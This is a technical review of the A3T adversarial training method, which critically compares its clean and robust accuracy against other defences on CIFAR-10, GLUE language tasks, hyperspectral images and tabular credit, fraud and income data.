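Training ran for 100 epochs, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and was divided by ten at epochs 75 and 90. Clean accuracy was 87.30% for plain adversarial training, 84.24% for MART and 88.98% for A3T. Under FGSM and twenty-step PGD attacks, A3T was also about two percentage points more accurate than plain adversarial training.

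RobustBench lists a wide network with standard training at 94.78% clean accuracy, about 7.5 points above the plain adversarially trained model. A3T recovers 1.7 of those points, a little over a fifth. If the whole loss is overfitting, as Altinisik and colleagues use the word, A3T leaves most of the overfitting in place.

The 2022 preprint and the journal version describe the comparison between A3T and MART differently. The preprint says that MART was 2 to 3 points more robust than A3T, but its own PGD results show MART leading by 1.7 points at the best checkpoint and not at all at the last. The journal version says that A3T did better in three of the four robustness comparisons, which fits the PGD results better.

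### How comparable the baselines are

The scores for plain adversarial training come from an earlier run. They are 87.30% on clean images, 56.10% under FGSM at both checkpoints, and 52.68% and 49.31% under PGD. The MART paper by Wang and colleagues reported the same five numbers two years earlier, and two separate training runs would be unlikely to match to the second decimal place on all of them. Both papers used the same network and learning rate schedule, so the comparison still has some value, but it can't separate the effect of A3T from the effects of different code or random seeds.

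Such differences can be larger than A3T's gain. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), which introduced AWP, reports 56.10% accuracy under twenty-step PGD for a plain adversarially trained WideResNet. That is 3.4 points above the score that Altinisik and colleagues used, which A3T beat by only about two points.

The FGSM score of 56.10% for plain training on the wide network also looks too low. Wang and colleagues measured 61.89% under FGSM for plain training on ResNet-18, a smaller network that was five points less robust than the wide network under PGD. The other three methods in their comparison all scored above 63% under FGSM on the wide network. A two-point lead over 56.10% is therefore weak evidence of better robustness.

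Altinisik and colleagues ran MART with ordinary cross-entropy instead of its boosted cross-entropy, reasoning that any adversarial training method could use the boosted loss. This allows a fair comparison of how the methods treat misclassified samples, but it puts MART as a complete method at a disadvantage. With the boosted loss, Wang and colleagues' wide network had almost the same clean accuracy as MART without it, 84.17%, but reached 58.56% under PGD at its best checkpoint, roughly four points above A3T. The choice of loss therefore does not explain A3T's lead in clean accuracy, but it does make A3T look closer to MART under PGD. Running A3T with the boosted loss would have given a second fair comparison.

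### The AutoAttack comparison

Published PGD scores are hard to compare because papers use different numbers of training epochs and different attack step sizes. Altinisik and colleagues therefore used AutoAttack. They trained A3T and A3T+ with the settings described above, reran CAT, and took most of the other scores from the AutoAttack leaderboard. All the models were thus evaluated with the same attack, although their training was not standardized.

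The table gives accuracies in per cent. Bilateral adversarial training perturbs the labels as well as the images.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3T+ | 87.80 | 55.59 | 71.7 |
| CAT | 86.16 | 55.79 | 71.0 |
| A3T | 88.98 | 52.07 | 70.5 |
| MART | 83.62 | 55.69 | 69.7 |
| Plain adversarial training | 87.14 | 44.04 | 65.6 |
| MMA | 84.36 | 41.44 | 62.9 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80 | 29.35 | 61.1 |

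A3T is eight points more robust than plain adversarial training here, but the baseline is the model that Mądry and colleagues released, not the one used in the PGD comparison. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% accuracy under twenty-step PGD for their wide network, while the baseline in the PGD comparison scored 52.68% at its best checkpoint.

A3T loses its lead in robustness when compared with stronger plain models. RobustBench lists Rice and colleagues' early-stopped model at 85.34% clean and 53.42% AutoAttack accuracy, although its network is twice as wide. The plain model in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* is a closer match, with 86.07% and 52.60%. Compared with that model, A3T has 0.5 points lower robust accuracy and 2.9 points higher clean accuracy, which is a larger clean accuracy gain than it had over the weaker baseline.

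By contrast, the MART score of 55.69% under AutoAttack is probably too high. Altinisik and colleagues used a checkpoint that Wang and colleagues released with their code. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) also tested a released MART checkpoint of this architecture and found the same clean accuracy, 83.62%. That checkpoint's robust accuracy fell to 53.67% under the most effective attack in the test, at the same budget of 8/255. AutoAttack should normally find at least as many failures as a single attack, so 55.69% is hard to believe if the two checkpoints are the same.

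Other groups' AutoAttack scores for MART are lower still:

- *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, which shares an author with the MART paper, gives 51.10%.
- Yang and colleagues measured 51.84%.
- *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) reproduced MART on WideResNet-34-10 and found 49.11%, with a higher clean accuracy of 86.10%.

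All three are below A3T's 52.07%. Altinisik and colleagues therefore probably overstated A3T's advantage over plain adversarial training and understated its advantage over MART. A3T seems to beat MART on both clean and robust accuracy.

The best-controlled comparison in the table is between A3T+ and CAT, because the same team ran both. On the 10,000 test images, A3T+ correctly labels 164 more clean images than CAT but 20 fewer attacked images. The difference of 20 could easily be due to chance. The difference of 164 is less likely to be, but only repeated runs would show how much of it comes from the random seed.

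### What the average hides

Altinisik and colleagues summarise the trade-off by averaging clean and robust accuracy. A3T+ has the highest average, but CAT scores slightly higher than A3T. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* ranks methods by the sum of the two accuracies, which always gives the same order as the average.

Very different models can have the same average. Croce and Hein tested a model by Kim and Wang that had 91.51% clean accuracy but 34.22% under AutoAttack. Its average is 62.9, the same as MMA's, although MMA is seven points more robust and seven points less accurate on clean images. Any error in the robust score also affects the average. Kim and Wang originally reported 57.23% robust accuracy, which would have given their model an average of 74.4, higher than that of any method in the table above.

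An average treats a point of clean accuracy as worth exactly as much as a point of robust accuracy. This is the right exchange rate if an attacker alters half of all inputs, chosen at random. If the attacker alters a share q instead, the expected accuracy is

$$(1-q)\cdot\text{clean} + q\cdot\text{robust}$$

The following calculation, which is not from the A3T paper, gives the value of q below which the first method in each pair is better. The plain model is the one with 86.07% clean accuracy and 52.60% AutoAttack accuracy.

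| Pair | Gain in clean accuracy | Loss in robust accuracy | First method is better if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3T and A3T+ | 1.18 | 3.52 | 25% |
| A3T and CAT | 2.82 | 3.72 | 43% |
| A3T and plain | 2.91 | 0.53 | 85% |
| A3T+ and CAT | 1.64 | 0.20 | 89% |

A3T suits applications where attacks are rare. If an attacker can alter every input, only robust accuracy matters, and A3T's is the lowest in each of its three pairs.

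A single pair of clean and robust accuracy scores can't show whether a method improves the trade-off between them or only moves along it. In *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (2020), lowering the weight of the robustness penalty in TRADES from 6 to 1 raised clean accuracy from 84.92% to 88.64% and cut AutoAttack accuracy from 52.64% to 48.11%. The average of the two fell by only 0.4 points.

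A3T beats the TRADES model with the lower weight on both measures, by 0.3 points on clean images and 4.0 under AutoAttack, so its high clean accuracy isn't simply what a weaker robustness penalty would have given. But unlike Balaji and colleagues in their study of IAAT, Altinisik and colleagues did not train plain models with smaller perturbation budgets, so it is unclear how much of A3T's gain over plain adversarial training a smaller budget could have produced.

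Other methods reach similar or better results without attacking the predicted label. The next table compares WideResNet-34-10 models trained without extra data. *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* introduced LBGAT. The last three rows are RobustBench entries. LBGAT was tested with a perturbation budget very slightly smaller than 8/255.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| A3T | 88.98 | 52.07 |
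| A3T+ | 87.80 | 55.59 |
| LBGAT | 88.22 | 52.86 |
| AWP | 85.36 | 56.17 |
| *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) | 88.71 | 57.81 |

LBGAT is within a point of A3T on both measures and predates it by two years. The augmentation method, from the same year as the A3T preprint, nearly matches A3T's clean accuracy, is 5.7 points more robust, and beats A3T+ on both measures. These results don't refute the claim that attacks on misclassified samples cause overfitting, since several changes to training could each help. But A3T's scores are not unusual enough to support that claim by themselves.

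### What the loss plots can show

Altinisik and colleagues also plotted how the loss changes around test images for plain adversarial training, MART and A3T. From each image x, they moved in two directions at once:

$$x + \lambda_g\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big) + \lambda_r R$$

The first direction is the gradient direction that FGSM uses. The second, R, is random, with every entry equal to +1 or −1. The loss barely changed in the random direction for any of the three methods. In the gradient direction, it rose least for A3T, which the paper interprets as a sign of a smoother loss.

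Each plot covers only two directions in an input space of about 3,000 dimensions, so it cannot show adversarial examples that lie elsewhere. Moving along the gradient axis amounts to running FGSM attacks of different sizes. A3T was no more robust than a well-trained plain model under AutoAttack, which searches much more widely.

A flatter loss can also come from lower confidence. Suppose a two-class model scores the true class 3 points above the wrong class on a clean image, and 1 point below it after an attack. The loss rises from 0.05 to 1.31. Dividing all scores by four leaves every prediction unchanged, but the loss then rises only from 0.39 to 0.83. This rescaling would not have changed a plot of accuracy over the same directions.

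*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* links the robust generalisation gap to how sharply the loss changes with the network's weights, rather than with its input. Adding adversarial weight perturbation to plain adversarial training raised AutoAttack accuracy from 52.60% to 54.04%, while clean accuracy fell by half a percentage point. Altinisik and colleagues' plots hold the weights fixed, so they do not test this explanation.

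### Replications and other image datasets

No independent group appears to have published a replication of A3T's image results or used A3T as a baseline in a later paper. RobustBench does not list A3T. Altinisik and colleagues have released their code, so others could check the results.

The higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 suggests that A3T can work beyond the two-class case covered by its theorem. The most useful missing test is CIFAR-100, which would be harder because it has 100 classes, and which has existing scores for comparison. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* reports 57.75% clean and 24.89% AutoAttack accuracy for MART on the same architecture, and 57.61% and 26.88% for TRADES.

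### Errors that collapse into one class

Altinisik and colleagues' argument concerns how far attacks push misclassified samples into the wrong region, but the class that region belongs to also matters. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image*, using hyperspectral images, which record hundreds of narrow bands of light at each point instead of three colours. Classifiers use these images to identify ground cover such as crops, soil or asphalt.

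After plain adversarial training with five-step PGD and a perturbation budget of 8/255, a ResNet-18 mislabeled images from many classes as the same class. On images of Pavia University, it tended to mislabel other surfaces as meadows, and bare soil accounted for a disproportionate share of these errors. On images of the Salinas Valley, the wrong answer was usually a class called "grapes untrained". Attacking the test images made the pattern stronger. The pattern did not appear on EuroSAT or SAT-4, two sets of ordinary satellite images, where errors were spread more evenly.

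Zhang, Jiang and colleagues trace the pattern to what attacks do to the spectrum, the brightness of a surface in each band. Attacked spectra become jagged, and the spectrum of bare soil loses features that distinguish it from vegetation. To measure how distinct a class is, they average its spectra and compute the mean angle to the average spectra of the other classes:

$$\theta_k = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{l\neq k}\cos^{-1}\left(\frac{\mu_k\cdot\mu_l}{\|\mu_k\|\,\|\mu_l\|}\right)$$

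where μ<sub>k</sub> is the average spectrum of class k and K is the number of classes. Attacks reduced this angle from 65.0° to 49.9° for meadows and from 70.7° to 54.2° for bare soil, so the classes became harder to tell apart.

Class size is another possible cause. Meadows and untrained grapes are the largest classes in their datasets, whereas the classes in EuroSAT are similar in size. A model with low confidence tends to predict the most common class, however the attack changes the spectrum. Training on equally sized classes would separate the two explanations.

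On Salinas, the model trained with plain adversarial training made most of its errors even without an attack. Its accuracy was 87.19% on clean images and 86.40% under 50-step PGD. A variant that begins with standard training and adds a loss on clean images reached 99.64% clean accuracy with the same network, but only 62.90% under attack. Plain adversarial training thus lost more than 12 points of clean accuracy that the network could reach, and A3T is meant to reduce this kind of loss.

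Zhang, Jiang and colleagues reduced that loss without making misclassified samples easier. Their method, AT-HARL, keeps the usual attack and adds two terms to the training objective. The first gives more weight to classes whose spectra resemble those of other classes. The second adjusts each class's weight for its size and the share of errors it attracts. The table gives accuracies in per cent and has no AutoAttack result for Salinas because of memory limits.

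| Dataset | Clean, plain | Clean, AT-HARL | AutoAttack, plain | AutoAttack, AT-HARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavia | 97.09 | 97.94 | 72.85 | 76.91 |
| Salinas | 87.19 | 89.35 | – | – |
| Houston | 92.50 | 94.90 | 27.52 | 31.56 |
| Washington | 88.14 | 97.98 | 77.77 | 89.52 |

Clean and robust accuracy both rose in every comparison that used AutoAttack, and on Salinas, accuracy under 50-step PGD rose by 1.3 points. On these datasets, changing the balance between classes recovered some clean accuracy while training still attacked every misclassified sample.

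The study also found that standard training before adversarial training, which Altinisik and colleagues used in their two-crescent experiment, can reduce robustness. On the Washington images, starting with standard training raised clean accuracy from 88.14% to 93.36% but cut AutoAttack accuracy from 77.77% to 35.15%. On Pavia, it lowered both clean and AutoAttack accuracy.

A3T might suit hyperspectral data better than CIFAR-10. If most misclassified samples have the same wrong label, the choice for each is mainly between that label and its true class, which is closer to the theorem's two-class setting. Attacking the label "meadows" on a misclassified patch of soil would then be more likely to move it towards "bare soil" than towards a third class. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not include A3T in their experiments, so this remains untested.

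## Evidence from language and tabular tasks

On CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by several points, and A3T recovers some of that loss. In language and tabular tasks, plain adversarial training often lowers clean accuracy only slightly or even raises it, so A3T has less to recover. Altinisik and colleagues tested A3T on seven language datasets and three tabular ones, and reported better generalisation in both domains. Most of the gain in language comes from one dataset on which plain adversarial training failed almost completely.

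### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

PGD changes its input in small steps, which text does not allow because words are discrete. Attacks on the text itself usually replace words with near-synonyms. A sentence of m words with n possible replacements for each has (n + 1)<sup>m</sup> versions, so 20 words with five replacements each give about 3.7 quadrillion.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. An embedding-space attack perturbs these numbers instead of the words, following the gradient as PGD does with pixels. Training on perturbed embeddings is much faster than training on word substitutions. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT, a widely used language model, on film reviews.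 Standard fine-tuning took 79 minutes, training on perturbed embeddings took 158, and training on word substitutions took about 1,500 to 1,600.

The perturbed embeddings rarely match real words, so an attacker who can only type text could not submit them. Altinisik and colleagues acknowledge this but treat the attack as a worst case, which is true only within its perturbation budget. An embedding attack shifts every token's embedding slightly, while replacing one word may move that word's embedding much further than the budget allows. A model can therefore withstand one kind of attack and fail under the other.

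The perturbation budget is also harder to interpret for embeddings than for pixels, because embeddings have no fixed range. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) limits each token's perturbation to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding length. A3T's language experiments used a fixed limit of 0.01, which could be large or negligible depending on the scale of the embeddings.

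Some theory supports training this way. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies linear transformers, a simplified form of the networks behind language models. It derives an upper bound on their error under attacks made of real tokens, and the bound falls as the embedding perturbations used in training grow.

### A3T on the GLUE tasks

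GLUE is a collection of English language-understanding tasks. For each of seven tasks, Altinisik and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa-base, a successor to BERT, with three epochs of standard training. They then froze the first five layers and trained for three more epochs with standard training, plain adversarial training or A3T. Training and testing both used three-step PGD on the embeddings. Scores are percentage accuracies, except for CoLA, which uses a correlation between predicted and true labels, multiplied by 100.

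| Task | Clean, standard | Clean, plain | Clean, A3T | Attacked, standard | Attacked, plain | Attacked, A3T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 88.7 | 69.8 | 88.9 | 12.0 | 65.6 | 63.5 |
| QNLI (answers to questions) | 92.1 | 92.6 | 92.3 | 40.1 | 50.5 | 55.8 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 45.8 | 63.7 | 68.3 |
| RTE (inference) | 73.3 | 71.9 | 77.2 | 1.2 | 31.2 | 29.7 |
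| SST-2 (sentiment) | 93.0 | 93.9 | 94.0 | 23.1 | 50.4 | 50.3 |
| MNLI (inference) | 86.1 | 86.8 | 86.5 | 4.7 | 33.2 | 43.7 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 61.7 | 37.0 | 37.7 | −91.4 | −23.0 | −29.0 |

A3T averages 88.4% on clean inputs over the six accuracy tasks, 4.0 points above plain adversarial training, but most of that lead comes from MRPC. Without MRPC, the averages are 88.3% for A3T, 87.3% for plain adversarial training and 87.2% for standard training, so on the other five tasks plain adversarial training caused no average loss of clean accuracy for A3T to repair. The remaining 1.0-point lead comes from RTE, where A3T is 5.3 points ahead. Over the other four tasks, A3T is 0.1 points behind. RTE's validation set has only 277 pairs, so the 5.3-point gap is about 15 answers, and the paper gives one score per task with no measure of variation between runs.

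Plain adversarial training's 69.8% on MRPC is close to the score from always answering "paraphrase", which is 68.4% on the validation set, where 279 of the 408 pairs are paraphrases. If Altinisik and colleagues used that set, as is usual because GLUE withholds its test labels, the difference is about six pairs. The model had already been through three epochs of standard training, so the adversarial phase probably undid most of what it had learned. That would be underfitting rather than a decision boundary fitted too closely to the training samples.

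Fine-tuning on a small dataset can fail with an unlucky random seed, and only repeated runs could show whether that happened here. A3T may also be less prone to such failures because, when a model starts to mislabel more samples on a two-class task like MRPC, A3T makes those samples easier, whereas plain adversarial training makes them harder. Fewer failed runs would be an advantage, but a separate one from reduced overfitting.

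The other task on which plain adversarial training did serious damage is CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. The score was 24.7 points lower than with standard training, and A3T recovered only 0.7 of those points. If attacks on misclassified samples were the main cause of lost clean performance, A3T should have recovered much more.

Under attack, A3T scores 4.6 to 10.5 points higher than plain adversarial training on QNLI, QQP and MNLI. Its scores are lower on the other four tasks, for example by 2.1 points on MRPC and 6.0 on CoLA. The results caption nevertheless describes A3T as on par with or better than plain adversarial training on all tasks.

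A constant answer is again a useful baseline, because no attack can change it. It scores at least 50% on a two-class task, at least 33.3% on MNLI, which has three classes, about 63% on QQP and 0 on CoLA. Plain adversarial training does not beat this baseline by more than a point on any task, while A3T does on the three largest datasets, QNLI, QQP and MNLI. These are A3T's best results in the language experiments, and they are for robustness, not clean accuracy. On the other four tasks, neither method does better than a constant answer, so the differences between them are weak evidence about useful robustness.

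### When adversarial training improves clean accuracy

Altinisik and colleagues, who compared training times for BERT, also found that training on perturbed embeddings can improve clean accuracy. They fine-tuned BERT on two sets of film reviews, IMDB and MR, then attacked the models with four word-substitution methods. The table gives clean accuracy and the average success rate of the attacks in per cent. The success rates are in the last two columns, where lower is better. A2T and BERT-Attack train on word substitutions, and back-translation trains on reviews translated into another language and back.

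| Training | Clean, IMDB | Clean, MR | Attack success, IMDB | Attack success, MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.49 | 85.27 | 63.8 | 62.0 |
| PGD on embeddings | 93.80 | 86.59 | 66.2 | 60.5 |
| A2T | 92.59 | 83.58 | 59.5 | 56.1 |
| BERT-Attack | 92.63 | 84.61 | 52.6 | 56.1 |
| Back-translation | 93.44 | 84.96 | 41.6 | 56.5 |

Training on perturbed embeddings gave the highest clean accuracy on both MR and IMDB. It also did better than standard training on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, which the models had not trained on. But it hardly helped against word substitutions on MR, and it made the model slightly more vulnerable to them on IMDB. Training on word substitutions lowered clean accuracy and improved robustness.

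Altinisik and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to substitutions that change a review's meaning but leave its label the same. The model then has to fit wrongly labelled samples, which encourages overfitting. This explanation resembles the memorisation account of Dong, Xu and colleagues, and it would apply whether or not the model had classified the original review correctly.

Their embedding method also trains on the clean reviews alongside the perturbed ones, unlike plain adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues defined it, which may explain part of the higher clean accuracy. Another possible reason is regularisation, which a one-dimensional example in the same paper illustrates. Suppose a model predicts y from x with slope θ, and training penalises any difference between its predictions for x and x + δ. The best slope for a fixed δ is

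$$\theta = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i (x_i^2 + \delta^2)}$$

The penalty adds a δ² term to the denominator, which shrinks the slope, as standard remedies for overfitting do. For the points (1, 0.5) and (2, 1), the slope falls from 0.50 to 0.36 when δ = 1. These two points have no noise, so shrinking the slope only makes the fit worse, but with noisy data it can reduce error on new samples.

In the GLUE results, plain adversarial training reduced clean performance only on the three smallest datasets, RTE, MRPC and CoLA. This does not fit well with Kurakin and colleagues' earlier suggestion that this kind of regularisation helps when labelled data are scarce.

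### Robust overfitting in language models

Language models show signs of robust overfitting, even when their clean accuracy improves. Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, trained BERT on SST-2 for up to 100 epochs with three embedding-space methods, FreeLB, TAVAT and InfoBERT. The loss on attacked training samples approached zero within a few epochs, while the loss on attacked test samples rose from early in training.

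Rising test loss is weaker evidence of overfitting than falling test accuracy, because a model can become more confident in the same wrong answers. Zhu and Rao also attacked the training samples again from new random starts. The loss of the FreeLB and TAVAT models stayed low until the new attacks took more than the ten steps used in training, then rose sharply. Zhu and Rao conclude that the models memorise the attacked training data.

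The next table shows accuracy (%) on clean text and under TextFooler, an attack that substitutes words. The SST-2 models are versions of BERT. The models for AG News, a set of news articles in four categories, are versions of DeBERTa-v3.

| Training | SST-2, clean | SST-2, TextFooler | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.97 | 7.00 | 93.10 | 12.60 |
| FreeLB | 92.32 | 8.94 | 95.20 | 26.00 |
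| TAVAT | 92.66 | 14.56 | 91.90 | 25.60 |
| InfoBERT | 92.32 | 6.31 | 93.90 | 27.50 |

Clean accuracy rose in five of the six comparisons with standard training. The TextFooler scores show that robustness in embedding space can carry over poorly to attacks on real text. In shorter runs on SST-2, FreeLB models had roughly 80% accuracy under PGD, compared with 8.94% under TextFooler in these longer runs.

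Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, and penalties on large weights did little to help. Flooding did more. It replaces the training loss J₀ with

$$J = |J_0 - b| + b$$

where b is a small threshold. With b = 0.1, a training loss of 0.04 becomes 0.16, and the model can lower this value only by raising its original loss back towards 0.1. Flooding stopped the rise in robust test loss and improved accuracy under PGD, which is consistent with Yu and colleagues' finding on images that raising very small losses prevents robust overfitting. Under TextFooler, it helped FreeLB and InfoBERT but made TAVAT worse on both datasets.

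A3T's language experiments give no information about robust overfitting because they report only one score per task, after three adversarial epochs, with no comparable curves. *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, a 2021 paper, describes overfitting as a dominant problem in adversarial fine-tuning. It adds that models also forget useful features from their original training, because adversarial examples differ from the text they learned on. Forgetting would explain the result on MRPC better than overfitting.

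### Large language models and unseen attacks

Research on adversarial training for large language models usually concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce harmful output. For these models, the main question about generalisation is whether training against some attacks protects against others. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) observes that many methods target a single attack setting and that researchers rarely test whether the protection transfers.

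*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) attributes poor transfer to scarce data. Small sets of harmful prompts cover little of the variety of natural language, and robust learning needs more samples, as Schmidt and colleagues argued. Models trained on these sets can still fail when an attacker translates a request or rewrites it in the past tense. The paper proposes replacing the fixed set with a generative model that supplies a wider range of prompts. Its explanation does not depend on a decline late in training or on a special role for misclassified samples.

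*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang and Birrell, 2026) takes the opposite approach to A3T. Its method, WARDEN, gives harder adversarial examples more weight. Zhang and Birrell report far fewer successful attacks across several models, with about the same effect on ordinary performance as earlier embedding-space methods. This shows that concentrating on hard cases need not reduce performance on ordinary inputs, but it does not refute A3T, because a jailbreak is not strictly a misclassified sample.

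Training on real adversarial text can also leave clean performance intact. In *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied a system that grades medical students' answers. They used three cheating strategies to create wrong answers and added these to the training data, rather than searching for perturbations that raise the loss. The table gives the percentage of these wrong answers that the system accepted.

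| Strategy | Before training | After training on all three | After training on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words copied from the question | 6.1 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Summary of the case | 18.9 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Correct and incorrect answers combined | 43.5 | 4.1 | 6.7 |

The system's score on genuine answers stayed at about 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training also protected the system against two of the three strategies that it had not included. The study does not report scores on the training answers, so it cannot show how much the system overfitted.

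### Predicting loan defaults

Altinisik and colleagues first tested A3T on tabular data without an attack. They used the Retail Credit Panel, a MATLAB dataset that records each borrower's risk, the year and whether the borrower defaulted. They trained a small neural network for 500 epochs, with adversarial perturbations from epoch 100, and compared its predicted default rate for each year with the real one. Averaged over 50 runs, A3T had a lower squared error than both plain adversarial training and standard training, though the results appear only in a plot.

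A3T's advantage over plain adversarial training probably has little to do with overfitting. Defaults are rare in most consumer lending. If the model gives every borrower a default probability below one half, it labels everyone "no default" and misclassifies every borrower who defaults.

In an invented example, two equal-sized groups of borrowers have risk scores of 0 and 1, with true default rates of 1% and 3% respectively. A linear logistic model predicts default from the score, with a perturbation budget of 0.2.

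| Group | True default rate | Predicted after plain adversarial training | Predicted after A3T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1% | 2% | 0.8% |
| High risk | 3% | 2% | 2.4% |

Plain adversarial training lowers the risk scores of borrowers who default and raises those of borrowers who repay. This hides the difference between the groups, so the model learns to ignore the score. A3T attacks the label "no default" for everyone, so it raises all scores by the same amount. The difference between the groups remains, and the predictions are only slightly too low.

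In this example, plain adversarial training underfits. A3T does better because it preserves the relation between risk and default, even though a better model would still misclassify every borrower who defaults. The example doesn't explain why A3T also beat standard training, which would predict 1% and 3% exactly.

### Card fraud and income

The remaining tabular experiments include attacks and use two datasets. One has 492 fraudulent card payments and about 10,000 genuine ones. The other, Adult, describes 32,000 people using nine features, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

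Altinisik and colleagues trained models with each method under 12 settings, combining two levels of starting noise, three step sizes and two perturbation budgets, 0.2 and 0.4. They tested every model against attacks with the same 12 settings and averaged its accuracy over the attacks and over five runs. They report that several A3T models were highly accurate under attack and lost only a little accuracy on clean data. These results also appear only in plots.

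Testing many settings is a strength, since a result at one setting could be due to a lucky choice. But the average over attacks doesn't show how a model does against the strongest one, which matters if the attacker can choose. Accuracy is also a poor measure for fraud detection. A model that labels every payment genuine detects no fraud, yet it is 95.3% accurate on this dataset, even under attack, because its answer never changes.

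The perturbations do not appear to be restricted to values that real tabular data can take. Altinisik and colleagues describe no limit beyond the budget, and they encode each category as a one-hot vector. An attack with a budget of 0.4 can turn (1, 0, 0) into (0.6, 0.4, 0.4), which describes no real person. It also cannot turn (1, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 0), a change an applicant might make by lying on a form. These experiments therefore measure stability under small numerical changes, and it is unclear how well that predicts resistance to a real attacker.

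### Attacks that respect real constraints

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested tabular models under attacks that must produce valid data. In its phishing dataset, for example, a web address must be at least as long as the host name it contains. In its credit dataset, the attack cannot change features that the lender controls. The attack combines gradient steps with a genetic search, and any attempt that breaks a rule counts as a failure. Among models with standard training, robustness to unconstrained attacks showed no relation to robustness under these rules, so A3T's results under unconstrained attacks may not hold under constrained ones.

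The next table shows how adversarial training changed clean accuracy, in percentage points, for five network designs.

| Dataset | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −95.8 |
| Credit | +4.4 | +1.2 | −1.5 | −50.8 | −67.4 |
| Malware | 0.0 | +1.0 | −3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Phishing | +0.3 | +0.8 | +0.9 | +1.0 | +6.1 |
| Intensive care | +1.8 | +0.5 | −0.2 | −15.1 | +18.6 |

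Clean accuracy rose in 11 cases, fell in nine and stayed the same in five. Apart from four large drops, no model lost more than three points. Robust accuracy often rose sharply, for example from 7.9% to 70.3% for TabTransformer on the credit data. Models thus usually either lost almost no clean accuracy or collapsed in training, whereas models on CIFAR-10 showed a steady loss of several points.

These scores probably cover only the class that an attacker wants to escape, such as phishing sites or rejected loans, since Simonetto and colleagues attack only that class. TabNet's accuracy on the credit data fell to 0.0%, which is hardly possible for a two-class task if the score covers both classes. A model can then gain accuracy by assigning more samples to the attacked class, so both the collapses and the gains are poor evidence of how well a model generalises overall.

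Other tabular studies also differ on how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review, finds 18 studies that use adversarial training as a defence and lists the difficulty of balancing robustness with clean accuracy as a key limitation. But *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found little effect on clean accuracy when it adversarially fine-tuned large pre-trained models for tabular data. Robustness did not reliably improve either, so the loss of clean accuracy may have been small partly because the training changed little.

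Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, used loan data from Lending Club and attacked only features that applicants can alter. Training against FGSM or PGD protected models well against other gradient-based attacks but poorly against random corruption of the data. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced robustness and preserved performance on clean data. These models failed most clearly at generalising from one kind of attack to another. A3T does not address this problem because it changes only the label that the attack targets.

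## Whether A3T reduces overfitting or trains on easier samples

Altinisik and colleagues interpret A3T's higher clean test accuracy as a sign of less overfitting. Test accuracy alone cannot show this, and they report no final training accuracy for any task, so the generalisation gap is unknown.

An alternative explanation is that A3T gives the model an easier task. It replaces attacks on misclassified samples with perturbations that usually make the true label easier to predict. Training with a smaller perturbation budget is also easier, and it raises clean accuracy but lowers robustness. A3T may have the same effect without reducing overfitting.

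| Measurement | If A3T reduces overfitting | If A3T only makes training easier |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training accuracy | Similar or lower | Higher, unless it is already near 100% |
| Clean generalisation gap | Narrower | Not necessarily narrower |
| Robust test accuracy | Similar or higher | Lower |
| Clean test accuracy when misclassified samples are neither attacked nor made easier | Higher than with plain training | Somewhat higher, but below A3T |

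The published test scores fit both explanations. Clean test accuracy was 87.30% for plain adversarial training and 88.98% for A3T. If both networks label every clean training image correctly, A3T narrows the gap between training and test accuracy from 12.70 points to 11.02. If training accuracy is instead 95% for plain adversarial training and 98% for A3T, the gap widens from 7.70 points to 9.02.

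### Evidence that the lost clean accuracy is overfitting

Training accuracies are available for other adversarially trained networks. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) lists a CIFAR-10 network with 100% training accuracy on both clean and attacked images, but 87.3% test accuracy on clean images. With standard training, clean accuracy was 100% on the training set and 95.2% on the test set. Adversarial training therefore widened the gap between clean training and test accuracy from 4.8 to 12.7 percentage points.

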